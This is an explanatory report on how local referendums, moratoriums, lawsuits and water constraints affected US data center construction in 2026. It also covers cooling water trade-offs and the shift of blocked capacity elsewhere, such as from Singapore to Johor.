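In some places, residents can force a referendum on a decision their council has made. Referendums generally cover legislative decisions such as rezoning, but not administrative ones such as building permits, and the two sides often disagree about which kind a decision is. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a Nebius data center. Petitions can also fail on technicalities. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800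 signatures against a 600-acre campus because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land.

A valid petition can hold up a decision for months before anyone votes. In Mason, Michigan, residents challenged a data center ordinance because they thought it was too weak. The mayor said waiting for a referendum would leave the ordinance suspended for five months, so the council repealed it.

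### A defeat in Ohio and a win in Arkansas

In Wilmington, Ohio, a developer proposed a $6 billion data center on four parcels zoned for rural homes, and the city rezoned the land for light industry. To force a referendum, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of turnout in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529 on March 20, 2026. Voters rejected all four rezonings on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), so the developer could not build the data center there.

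In Clarksville, Arkansas, where the data center developer Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion project, opposition began only after crews started clearing trees, Platt (2026) reports in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*. In July, the city council authorized up to $55 billion in bonds for the project and approved leasing it to two companies that would make agreed payments in place of taxes. Residents collected 425 signatures against each of the two ordinances, but voters upheld both on December 1, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*.

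The Clarksville vote was about the bonds, so rejecting them would not necessarily have stopped construction. It could have made the project more expensive, but by then the developer had committed money to the site. Opponents in Wilmington were in a stronger position because they challenged the zoning, without which the developer could not build there.

### How much opponents have blocked or delayed

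The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The project describes its work as objective and nonpartisan. It also sells detailed reports, one of them for $2,500, so it has a commercial interest in showing that local opposition is a serious risk.

The table gives its totals and two rough conversions of them into capacity. The lower conversion assumes that a project costs $30 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's approximate figure for a site including its chips, and the higher one assumes $10 billion.

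| Period | Projects | Announced value blocked or delayed | Capacity at $30 billion per GW | Capacity at $10 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | Not given | $64 billion | 2.1 GW | 6.4 GW |
| April to June 2025 | Not given | $98 billion | 3.3 GW | 9.8 GW |
| All of 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | 5.2 GW | 15.6 GW |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | 4.3 GW | 13.0 GW |
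| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 2.3 GW | 6.8 GW |

The periods overlap, so the rows should not be added together. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives the annual total for 2025, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives the first-quarter total. The second-quarter total, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), was about half the first-quarter total, but the first half of 2026 still exceeded all of 2025.

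Blocked and delayed projects affect computing capacity very differently. A blocked project will not go ahead at that site, at least in its current form, while a delayed one may open a few months late. The headline totals count both at full value, so a $10 billion project that loses three months counts as much as one that its developer abandons. A project that opponents delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next could also appear in both totals. Data Center Watch sells the project-level data that would help separate these cases.

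It can also be hard to tell whether opposition caused a delay. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found that developers planned to finish 140 projects with 16 GW of demand in 2026. The firm expected 30 to 50% of them to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists local opposition as one of three causes, along with limited power and shortages of grid equipment. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction in February. These projects may have had several problems before any neighbor objected.

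Announced values are a poor guide to capacity because some include the chips and others appear not to. An 800 MW campus proposed for Janesville, Wisconsin, had an estimated cost of $8 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt, according to Ballotpedia News. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the land, buildings and utility works alone. In Clarksville, the council authorized bonds worth more than eight times the project's announced cost.

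The total for the first half of 2026 was $198 billion, which converts to roughly 7 to 20 GW. The projects in Sightline's count average about 114 MW, so 120 projects of that size would come to about 14 GW, which is within that range.

Developers would not have built all of this anyway. In AEP Ohio's territory, developers signed contracts for only 43% of the capacity they had paid to have studied. At that rate, the projects affected in the first half of 2026 would have led to about 3 to 9 GW of contracted capacity, spread over several years. Even this estimate overstates the loss, because it includes delayed projects that may still open and blocked projects that developers may build elsewhere.

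Data center construction has reached a record. *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch* (Vincent, 2026) reports that capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% vacant. Local approvals now constrain new sites there, as do power and fiber connections. Opposition has probably slowed growth, but it has not stopped it.

### What voters decided in 2026

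By November 13, 2026, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 46, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states covers only November 3, and is quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Ballotpedia, an online guide to US elections that McCauley writes for, also counts six earlier votes. Its total of at least 50 measures in 13 states includes votes due in December.

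The two Clarksville votes bring the count to 49 measures, 46 of which went against data centers and three in their favor. Two more votes are due this month. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium, and on December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centers of 25 MW or more.

Thirteen of the 41 November measures would have helped data centers or expressed support for them, although CNBC describes all 41 as restrictions. Voters rejected all 13. The table groups the measures using Bonatesta's breakdown.

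| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, including bans on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Permission or negotiating terms for particular sites | 6 | Rejected |
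| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of the 40 results against data centers have no legal force, including all seven in Illinois. Another four of the 40 are the Wilmington rezonings, which all concern one project. The 17 bans are the most important results, and 11 of them are in Ohio.

Several Ohio cities, including Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned only data centers that use more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That is about 2% of what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw, so the limit rules out large AI campuses but allows small data centers. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, any project costing more than $450 million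 on the site of the proposed 800 MW campus needs voter approval.

The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large developments. The measure would not have affected a campus by Applied Digital, a data center developer, for which the city had approved rezoning in September 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor opposed the measure but also objected to treating the result as a simple vote on data centers.

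These results do not show how the whole country would vote, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, and most of the places that voted are small. A statewide vote could affect far more capacity. According to MultiState, a government relations firm, 23 states allow citizens to put initiatives on the ballot. Campaigners in Ohio had until July 1 to collect 413,487 signatures for a statewide ban on data centers above 25 MW, but Ohioans voted only on local measures.

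### Local and state moratoriums

At least 100 local governments had adopted moratoriums by late July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). By August, most states had at least one, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Most are pauses while officials write standards. But when hundreds of local governments write their own rules, developers spend more time and money finding a site.

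Many of these moratoriums have not stopped a specific project. Boise, Idaho, adopted one in November even though it had no applications for very large data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several similar cases. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development for six months after developers approached neighboring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, will not allow data centers until after 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed one. These moratoriums limit where companies can build, but their number is a poor measure of how much capacity they have blocked.

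Memphis is a more important case because it already hosts xAI's largest data centers. An 18-month moratorium failed in the city council on a 6–6 vote, but the council passed a 135-day pause by 7–5 on October 20, when Colossus 2 was already running.

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. The legislature had passed a bill in early June to freeze permits for 12 months, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order instead, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers of 50 MW or more. During that time, the state's environmental agency must identify possible new rules.

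A one-year pause is short compared with the several years that local approvals can take in some states. A developer in New York could use the time to buy land or arrange a grid connection, and so might lose much less than a year. The rules that follow could matter more than the pause itself. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that a bill with much stricter requirements was on its way to Hochul in early December. The bill's supporters argue that the executive order is too weak.

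Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium earlier in the year that would have barred permits until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. Three Maine communities then approved their own six-month moratoriums in November. A moratorium proposal in Oklahoma also failed, and lawmakers in at least 15 states have considered one. Supporters have also proposed a national moratorium in Congress.

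Texas matters more to AI companies than New York or Maine because it has Stargate Abilene and more announced on-site generation than any other state. Governor Greg Abbott, who paused new grid connections in August, lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Hinojosa had urged him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. She may not impose one herself, but developers can no longer assume that Texas will stay as welcoming.

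### Why people object, and what supporters offer

Seven in ten Americans oppose data centers near their homes, according to a June 2026 Heatmap Pro poll that Rogelberg cites. In an October Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction, Trapnell reports. Someone who opposes a data center nearby may still accept one in another county, but the Ohio result suggests that many people also support statewide limits.

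Electricity bills are one of residents' main concerns. Rogelberg cites studies estimating that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29% by the end of the decade. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Residents also object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland. Some are angry that officials signed nondisclosure agreements with developers, and others see data centers as a symbol of technology companies they distrust.

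Opposition crosses party lines. Heatmap Pro found that data centers were least popular among Democrats and young people but had lost support among all groups. Republican opponents often emphasize property values, utility rates and secrecy. Supporters of the industry, including the investor Kevin O'Leary, have claimed that Chinese entities fund some of the opposition, but experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence of this. Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups at the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier.

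Supporters point to tax revenue, jobs and new infrastructure. The tax revenue can be large for a small community. A 1 GW campus has roughly $9.5 billion of land, buildings and utility works, so a 1% property tax on those alone would raise $95 million a year. But many states and cities give up part of this revenue to attract developers. Ruddock cites an estimate by Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Many of the jobs are also temporary, because running a data center takes far fewer workers than building one.

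Data centers can lower or raise other customers' electricity bills. If the grid has spare capacity, a data center can reduce other customers' share of the cost of existing lines and power plants. But they can pay more if the utility has to build more, or if demand from data centers pushes up the price of scarce capacity, as in PJM. Tariffs like AEP Ohio's do little about the higher price of capacity.

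### Lawsuits, state override and federal permits

Developers have started to sue over local restrictions and have won some early cases, according to TechRadar. A developer can argue that a moratorium takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court made this argument difficult in 2002, when it held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that courts should weigh the circumstances, including how much the owner lost. However, it suggested that moratoriums longer than a year may deserve special skepticism. Pauses of six months or a year are therefore fairly safe from such a challenge, while Independence County's moratorium through 2031 is more open to one.

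State law can strengthen a developer's case against a local government that blocks a project. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a campus to serve OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, claiming the township had unlawfully excluded data centers. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead with conditions. Small local governments may struggle to pay for a long case against a company with billions of dollars at stake, so the threat of a lawsuit can sway them even if the developer might lose.

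State legislatures can also override local decisions, because cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state. In 2023, Michigan gave developers of large wind and solar farms a way to seek approval from a state commission instead of from local governments. A state could do the same for data centers, but this would be politically difficult while so many voters and state lawmakers want tighter limits.

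The federal government has less control over local land use. President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. The order can help a project that needs a federal environmental review, but it does not replace a county's zoning approval. The Wilmington project, for example, failed because of a local referendum, and a faster federal permit would not have saved it.

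### Effects on the most advanced AI

The five largest AI sites are all running, although some have faced strong opposition. Residents near Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, have put up signs calling for a ban on data centers, and xAI faced protests and a lawsuit over its turbines in the Memphis area.

Opposition to frontier projects has sometimes led to restrictions that came too late to stop them. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure that requires public approval for certain tax arrangements worth $10 million or more. A developer was already building a campus there for OpenAI and Oracle. The measure makes it harder to subsidize future large projects.

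The clearest delay to a frontier site is at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where opponents have challenged the air permits. Most of the projects in Data Center Watch's totals are probably much smaller. The 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026 were worth an average of $1.7 billion, enough for about 60 to 170 MW. But that average could include a few much larger campuses, and developers often keep their customers secret, so some blocked sites may have been meant for companies that build the most advanced models.

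Local opposition is more likely to affect sites planned to open in 2028 or later, since many of those still need approvals. A leading AI company can usually consider several locations and avoid those with bans, but it will have fewer options if more states and counties adopt bans. The largest campuses will be the hardest to place because they need a large power supply and a community willing to accept them in the same location.

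## Water supply and cooling

An AI campus can consume millions of gallons of water a day or almost none, depending on its cooling system. Some local authorities have refused to supply data centers with water. Developers can usually switch to a system that uses little water but more electricity, so a lack of water often increases demand for electricity.

### How heat leaves a chip

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which leaves the building in two stages. First, air or liquid carries the heat away from the servers. The densest AI servers need liquid, usually pumped through metal plates on top of the chips. Air still removes about 20% or more of the heat in a liquid-cooled cabinet, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). The liquid runs in a sealed loop, so this stage consumes no water.

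The second stage releases the heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates into a stream of air and takes heat with it. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over sealed pipes of warm liquid. It loses no water, but it can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the air, so the site may also need electric chillers on hot days. Some sites use dry coolers for most of the year and spray water into the incoming air during heat waves.

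The term "closed loop" can mislead because companies often apply it to only the first stage of cooling. Han and colleagues describe a technology company's data center in Indiana that has a closed loop for its servers but has secured 8 million gallons of water a day, partly for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source. Data centers consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, and most of the rest goes to a sewage treatment plant. Other users of public water systems consume about 12%.

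Data centers also consume water indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. Many gas, coal and nuclear plants evaporate water to cool their steam, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose water to evaporation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimates this indirect consumption at 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for the average US data center. Little of this is drinking water, and it may evaporate far from the data center, so it affects river basins more than the host town's supply.

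### How much water a gigawatt needs

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres a site consumes for each kWh of IT energy:

on-site water consumption = WUE × IT energy.

Running 1 GW of IT equipment all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. At 0.36 litres per kWh, the laboratory's US average for 2023, a site of that size would consume about 3.2 billion litres of water. A site that relied on evaporation all year would consume far more, plausibly about 1.8 litres per kWh (its WUE), because removing 1 kWh of heat takes about 1.5 litres of evaporated water and the site must also remove heat from its own cooling equipment.

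The table compares the results with New York City's average supply of about 3.8 billion litres a day. For irrigation, it assumes that a desert farm uses five acre-feet, or about 6.2 million litres, per acre each year.

| Cooling at a 1 GW site | WUE | Litres per year | Litres per day | Share of New York City's supply | Equivalent desert farmland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop with dry coolers | Near 0 | Close to none | Close to none | Near 0 | Near 0 |
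| US average | 0.36 | 3.2 billion | 8.6 million | 0.2% | 500 acres |
| Evaporation all year | 1.8 | 15.8 billion | 43 million | 1.1% | 2,600 acres |

These amounts are small for New York but large for a town. According to Business Day's *Thirsty data centres leave Latin Americans parched* (2023), 55,000 people in Montevideo, Uruguay, use 7.6 million litres of water a day. At that rate, the average site in the table would match the water use of about 63,000 people, and the fully evaporative site that of 313,000.

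WUE varies widely between companies. It ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 among 12 large operators whose 2024 figures Han and colleagues compiled. The national average may be higher than 0.36, because the laboratory's own totals for 2023, 66 billion litres of water and about 126 billion kWh of IT energy, work out to about 0.5.

Indirect consumption would be larger in most cases. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average PUE of 1.145 for AI facilities. A 1 GW site with that PUE would use about 10 billion kWh a year in total, and at the average rate its power plants would consume about 45 billion litres of water. Solar panels or gas engines would need far less.

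### Small national totals and large local peaks

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centers consumed 66 billion litres (17 billion gallons) of water directly in 2023 and nearly 800 billion litres indirectly. Smith and colleagues updated the laboratory's electricity estimates in June 2026 but not its water estimates. If direct water use grew at the rate they forecast for electricity use, it would reach about 64 billion gallons in 2030. Han and colleagues estimate 60 to 110 billion gallons, or 4 to 7% of the water consumed by customers of US public water systems.

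Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, DC, considers these totals too small to justify national concern. In *The AI water issue is fake*, he compares data centers to car factories, which also need careful planning but rarely provoke boycotts. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he estimates that US data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national freshwater consumption. The laboratory's direct and indirect figures add up to about 630 million gallons a day, which is much higher than his estimate but still less than 0.5% of the national total.

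Masley also found an error in a book by the journalist Karen Hao, which had claimed that a Google data center planned near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. The claim was about 1,000 times too high because of a unit error, according to WIRED (2025). Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave liters instead of cubic meters. Her corrected text says that the data center could still use more water than all of the area's roughly 88,000 residents.

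Han and colleagues focus on the hottest day of the year, because water utilities must build enough pipes, pumps and treatment plants to meet peak demand. A data center's peak can be many times its average. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with a requested peak of 700,000 gallons a day and an expected average of only 23,000. The utility would have to reserve capacity for about 30 times the site's average use, even though its annual consumption would look trivial.

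Evaporative cooling for 100 MW of computing equipment generally needs a peak supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, according to Han and colleagues, so 1 GW would need 5 to 25 million. Few utilities have that much to spare. In the latest national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people averaged 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity, and those serving more than 500,000 averaged 9.4 million.

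The amount of water capacity data centers will need depends heavily on the choice of cooling. If they keep using water as they did in 2024, they will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new peak capacity by 2030, at a cost of $7 billion to $58 billion. If the industry cuts its water use per kWh by 10% a year, they will need 227 to 604 million gallons a day.

AI companies can more easily afford new water infrastructure than wait for it to be built. A project in Indiana will add 25 million gallons a day of supply for $560 million, less than 2% of the roughly $30 billion cost of a 1 GW site. But the full project should take about six years, and the 8 million gallons a day reserved for a data center may not arrive until 2031. Han and colleagues warn that the data center may not be able to run at full capacity before then.

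Masley accepts that a data center can strain a local water system, so he and Han's group disagree mainly about how much the facts matter. Data centers use a small share of the country's water, but that does not help a town whose treatment plant is already full. However, Han and colleagues' larger forecasts assume that companies will keep cooling by evaporation, which they can avoid if they have enough electricity.

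### How much electricity dry cooling needs

Air cooling uses about 10% more energy than evaporative cooling on average and roughly twice that on a hot day, Google's Bikash Koley says in Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026). Han and colleagues' comparison of two Nevada data centers run by the same company supports his average. The one that relied mainly on non-evaporative cooling had an annual PUE 6 to 10% higher.

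Estimates for the summer peak vary more. A company building in Louisiana says evaporative cooling will cut its electricity demand by 25 to 35% when the grid is under the most strain, which means the data center would need 33 to 54% more power with dry cooling. The company was explaining why it wanted water, so it had a reason to emphasize the savings.

For a 1 GW site, 10% more electricity is about 1 billion kWh a year. That would cost $50 million to $100 million at $50 to $100 per MWh, or 1 to 2% of the yearly cost of power, chips and buildings. The extra power needed on hot days matters more, because a grid connection has to cover the peak. Suppose a 1.2 GW connection is enough for 1 GW of computing equipment with evaporative cooling. If the site would need 20% more power on a hot day with dry cooling, the same connection would support only about 830 MW. With the Louisiana figures, it would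 support 650 to 750 MW.

A developer could avoid much of this loss by using batteries or generators during the hottest hours. Newer AI hardware should also reduce it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes that liquid-cooled AI servers can accept cooling water at up to 45°C, which is warmer than the outside air on almost any day in most of the United States. Dry coolers can then remove most of the heat without chillers, although air-cooled parts still need lower temperatures.

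Dry cooling also moves some water consumption to power plants. At the average US rate, generating the extra billion kWh would consume about 4.5 billion litres. That is much less than the 15.8 billion litres a fully evaporative site would use, but more than the 3.2 billion for a site with average WUE. Evaporative cooling can therefore make sense where water is plentiful and the grid is short of power. About two-thirds of Google's data centers use evaporative cooling, though the company says its share of air-cooled sites is rising.

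### Tucson's Project Blue

The developer Beale Infrastructure planned a data center campus called Project Blue on 290 acres of county land outside Tucson, Arizona. A county memo named Amazon Web Services as the intended user. Pima County rezoned the land and agreed to sell it in June 2025, but Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site so the campus could use city water for cooling.

The city's staff argued that there was enough water. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page estimated that the campus and a second site would need about 1,910 acre-feet (2.4 billion litres) of reclaimed water a year. That was 6% of the reclaimed supply, of which the city's customers used about 40%. Beale would use drinking water for less than two years, build the pipeline for reclaimed water and replace all the water it consumed. It could do this by paying the city $750 per acre-foot, or about $1.4 million a year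 for both sites.

The Tucson city council rejected Project Blue in August 2025 after intense public opposition. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) noted that the developer, Beale, could still build outside the city. Beale then kept the county site and switched to air cooling, which uses no water for industrial cooling, according to the Arizona Daily Star. It did not ask the utility for more power, and said that instead "less energy is made available for computing".

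Opponents also targeted the water that builders needed. Cree (2026), in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*, reported in July that a local business had stopped selling water to a Project Blue contractor after a public backlash. Construction continued. By December 2026, crews had drilled wells on the site, and the wells' owner had state permits to pump 96 acre-feet a year, according to Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*. That is 5% of the amount in the original plan for the two sites.

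Beale now says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028. The city had said on its page that the phase could open as early as 2027, so the project may be a year or more late, though the water dispute may not be the only reason. The council's refusal saved a large amount of water and probably reduced the site's computing capacity, but it did not keep the data center out of the area.

### Chile and Uruguay

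Google made the same switch in Chile and Uruguay. The data center it originally planned for Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, would have used 7 billion litres of water a year, according to AFP's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centers* (2024). Chile had been in drought for more than a decade, and Google held rights to pump from the aquifer beneath Santiago.

Residents and the municipality of Cerrillos challenged the permit for Google's data center in 2020. In February 2022, Google proposed replacing the cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, and all the challengers withdrew except one resident, who continued the case against the original plan. According to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission*, the environmental court found that officials had not properly ruled out harm to the water supply and had to consider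 climate change.

The court partially reversed the permit in February 2024, according to Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). Google then decided to restart the approval process with an air-cooled design, Heise's *Potential environmental impact* reports. More than four years had passed since the first approval, so the legal process delayed the company far longer than the change of equipment should have.

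In Uruguay, Google had expected a data center near Montevideo to use about 2.7 billion litres of water a year. A record drought in 2023 nearly exhausted the capital's drinking water, and the company chose more expensive air cooling. The Tucson project also ended up with air cooling, even though Tucson had unused reclaimed water.

### Water rights in California

A developer may also lack the right to use water that is physically available. The Imperial Irrigation District denied cooling water to the developer of a proposed AI data center in California's Imperial Valley. The developer is suing the district for 287 million gallons of Colorado River water a year for the project, which could become the state's largest, according to TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026). It hopes to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland, according to Fadilpasic's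 *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling* (2026).

The developer wants about 880 acre-feet of water a year, or about 0.03% of the district's annual entitlement of 3.1 million acre-feet from the Colorado River. Most of that entitlement goes to farms, where 880 acre-feet would irrigate about 180 acres at five acre-feet per acre. The river is badly overused, but the data center would use so little of its water that the dispute is about who may use the water and for what.

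### What companies have to report

Poor data make it harder for communities to judge a project. U.S. states regulate water consumption, and each can make its own rules, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026). Texas requires data centers to report their water use, and in September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered penalties for those that avoid reporting it, according to Urbano's *Weekly Briefing* (2026). Google has proposed a voluntary industry standard that includes annual disclosure.

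Lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta persuaded the European Commission to keep data centers' water consumption secret, according to an investigation cited in *AI is thirsty* (Kapanadze, 2026). Without site-level data, a town cannot easily check a developer's promises against the company's record elsewhere.

Annual reporting would still leave out peak use, the figure that matters most to a water utility. The Microsoft site in Wisconsin would report average use of 23,000 gallons a day but not its 700,000-gallon peak. Han and colleagues recommend that companies also report their peak use, which they rarely do now.

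### Whether water limits AI

Water does not limit AI computing nationally. If every US data center used evaporative cooling today and switched to dry cooling, they would need about 10% more electricity over a year, based on Google's figure. Smith and colleagues expect data centers' electricity use to grow by about 21% a year, so the switch would add about as much demand as six months of growth. The actual increase would be smaller because many sites already use little water. But the extra demand would be greatest on hot afternoons, when many grids have the least power to spare.

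Han and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy E3 that within five years water will matter more than power in choosing sites. This seems unlikely for the largest AI campuses. Dry cooling lets a developer replace most of its cooling water with electricity, but there is no substitute for the electricity that runs the chips. The forecast is more plausible where water and power are both scarce, since a developer there may not be able to get the extra power that dry cooling needs.

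Some towns and river basins face physical limits on water supply. An official in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" when a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day. Such limits may become more common, because two-thirds of new US data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). These limits mainly rule out heavy use of evaporative cooling, so a dry-cooled campus could still be possible in the same place.

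Water can stop a project more easily when it gives officials or courts a reason to refuse a permit. Switching to dry cooling may remove that reason, as it did for Beale, which no longer needed Tucson's water or annexation. It does not prevent refusal on other grounds. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, a dry-cooled gigawatt campus could stay below the city's water threshold but would still need voters' approval because of its power use.

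## Moving data centers to other regions and countries

A developer that cannot build in one place may build in another. The leakage rate is the share of blocked capacity that moves in this way:

leakage rate = capacity built elsewhere because of the limit ÷ capacity the limit blocked.

If a limit blocks 10 GW of data centers and developers build 7 GW elsewhere as a result, leakage is 70% and the net loss is 3 GW. The 7 GW may also open later than planned. Over five years, the original 10 GW would have provided 50 gigawatt-years of computing. Losing 3 GW would remove 15 gigawatt-years, and delaying the other 7 GW by a year would remove another 7. The limit would therefore remove 44% of the computing in that period, but only 30% of the capacity permanently.

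Leakage is hard to measure because it depends on what developers would have done without the limit. Some blocked projects would have failed anyway. If a company was always going to build in both Ohio and Texas, its Texas site does not replace a blocked one in Ohio. The leakage rate depends on how large an area the limit covers. A developer facing a county ban may need to move only a few miles, while a national ban would force it to find power, capital and a trustworthy government abroad.

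### Which computing can move

Training is the easiest work to move because a company can copy the training data to a distant site in advance and nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as far less tied to location than inference, which works better close to users.

Distance matters little for chatbots, even between continents. A question from New York would take about 55 milliseconds to reach Abu Dhabi through optical fiber by the shortest route. The delay would matter more for voice assistants and for software that makes hundreds of short requests in a row.

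Ordinary cloud services are harder to move than AI training. Cloud companies often run several data centers close together so that each can keep an up-to-date copy of the same data. CBRE's *Europe Data Centres* (2026) notes that large cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips look for sites near these clusters or near a customer's operations. A limit on data centers in a big city may therefore push AI training out while cloud companies stay and compete for the remaining space.

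### Moves within the United States

Data Center Watch's totals for blocked US projects don't record where developers build next, so they can't be used to calculate how much blocked development moves elsewhere. Some developers have barely had to move. When Tucson refused to annex Project Blue, Beale kept the same land and changed the cooling system. xAI kept its chips in Memphis and put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi.

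Forecasts for individual cities suggest that growth is shifting toward places with available power. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) forecasts that North America's IT capacity will grow by 65% between 2025 and 2027. The forecast is only 26% for Silicon Valley, where finished buildings have stood empty for lack of power, but 135% for Dallas and 191% for Reno, Nevada, about 300 km from Silicon Valley. Some of Reno's growth is probably displacement, but the city also has cheaper land and would have attracted data centers anyway.

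Columbus, Ohio, is an exception. Its capacity should grow by 69%, slightly faster than the continent's, despite AEP Ohio's moratorium and strict tariff. Developers with earlier contracts could keep building there.

A large AI company that loses one site can probably find another in the United States, but overall leakage could still be low. Very little capacity in the main US markets is vacant. If the company outbids a smaller rival for a site the rival would have used, it loses little, but the rival may have nowhere to build. If the rival can't build, total computing falls by almost as much as if the large company had given up. Leakage is high only if developers can open sites that would otherwise have stayed empty.

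### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land, water and electricity. It added roughly 150 MW a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. In 2021 it had about 1,000 MW of IT capacity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022).

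The government reopened the market cautiously. It provisionally awarded 80 MW to four bids and later offered at least 300 MW more, according to DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025). Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. For 2021, the table uses the ministry's figure for Singapore and DC Byte's figure for Johor, from w.media's *Johor* (2024). For later years, it uses Knight Frank's figures.

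| Place | IT capacity in 2021 (MW) | 2025 (MW) | 2027 forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,154 |
| Johor | 10 | 872 | 1,740 |

At its earlier pace, Singapore would have added about 600 MW between 2021 and 2025. It added about 110 MW, 490 MW less. Johor added about 860 MW, or 175% of that shortfall. According to BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025), DC Byte counted only 487 MW in Johor in mid-2025. With that count, Johor's additions would equal 97% of the shortfall.

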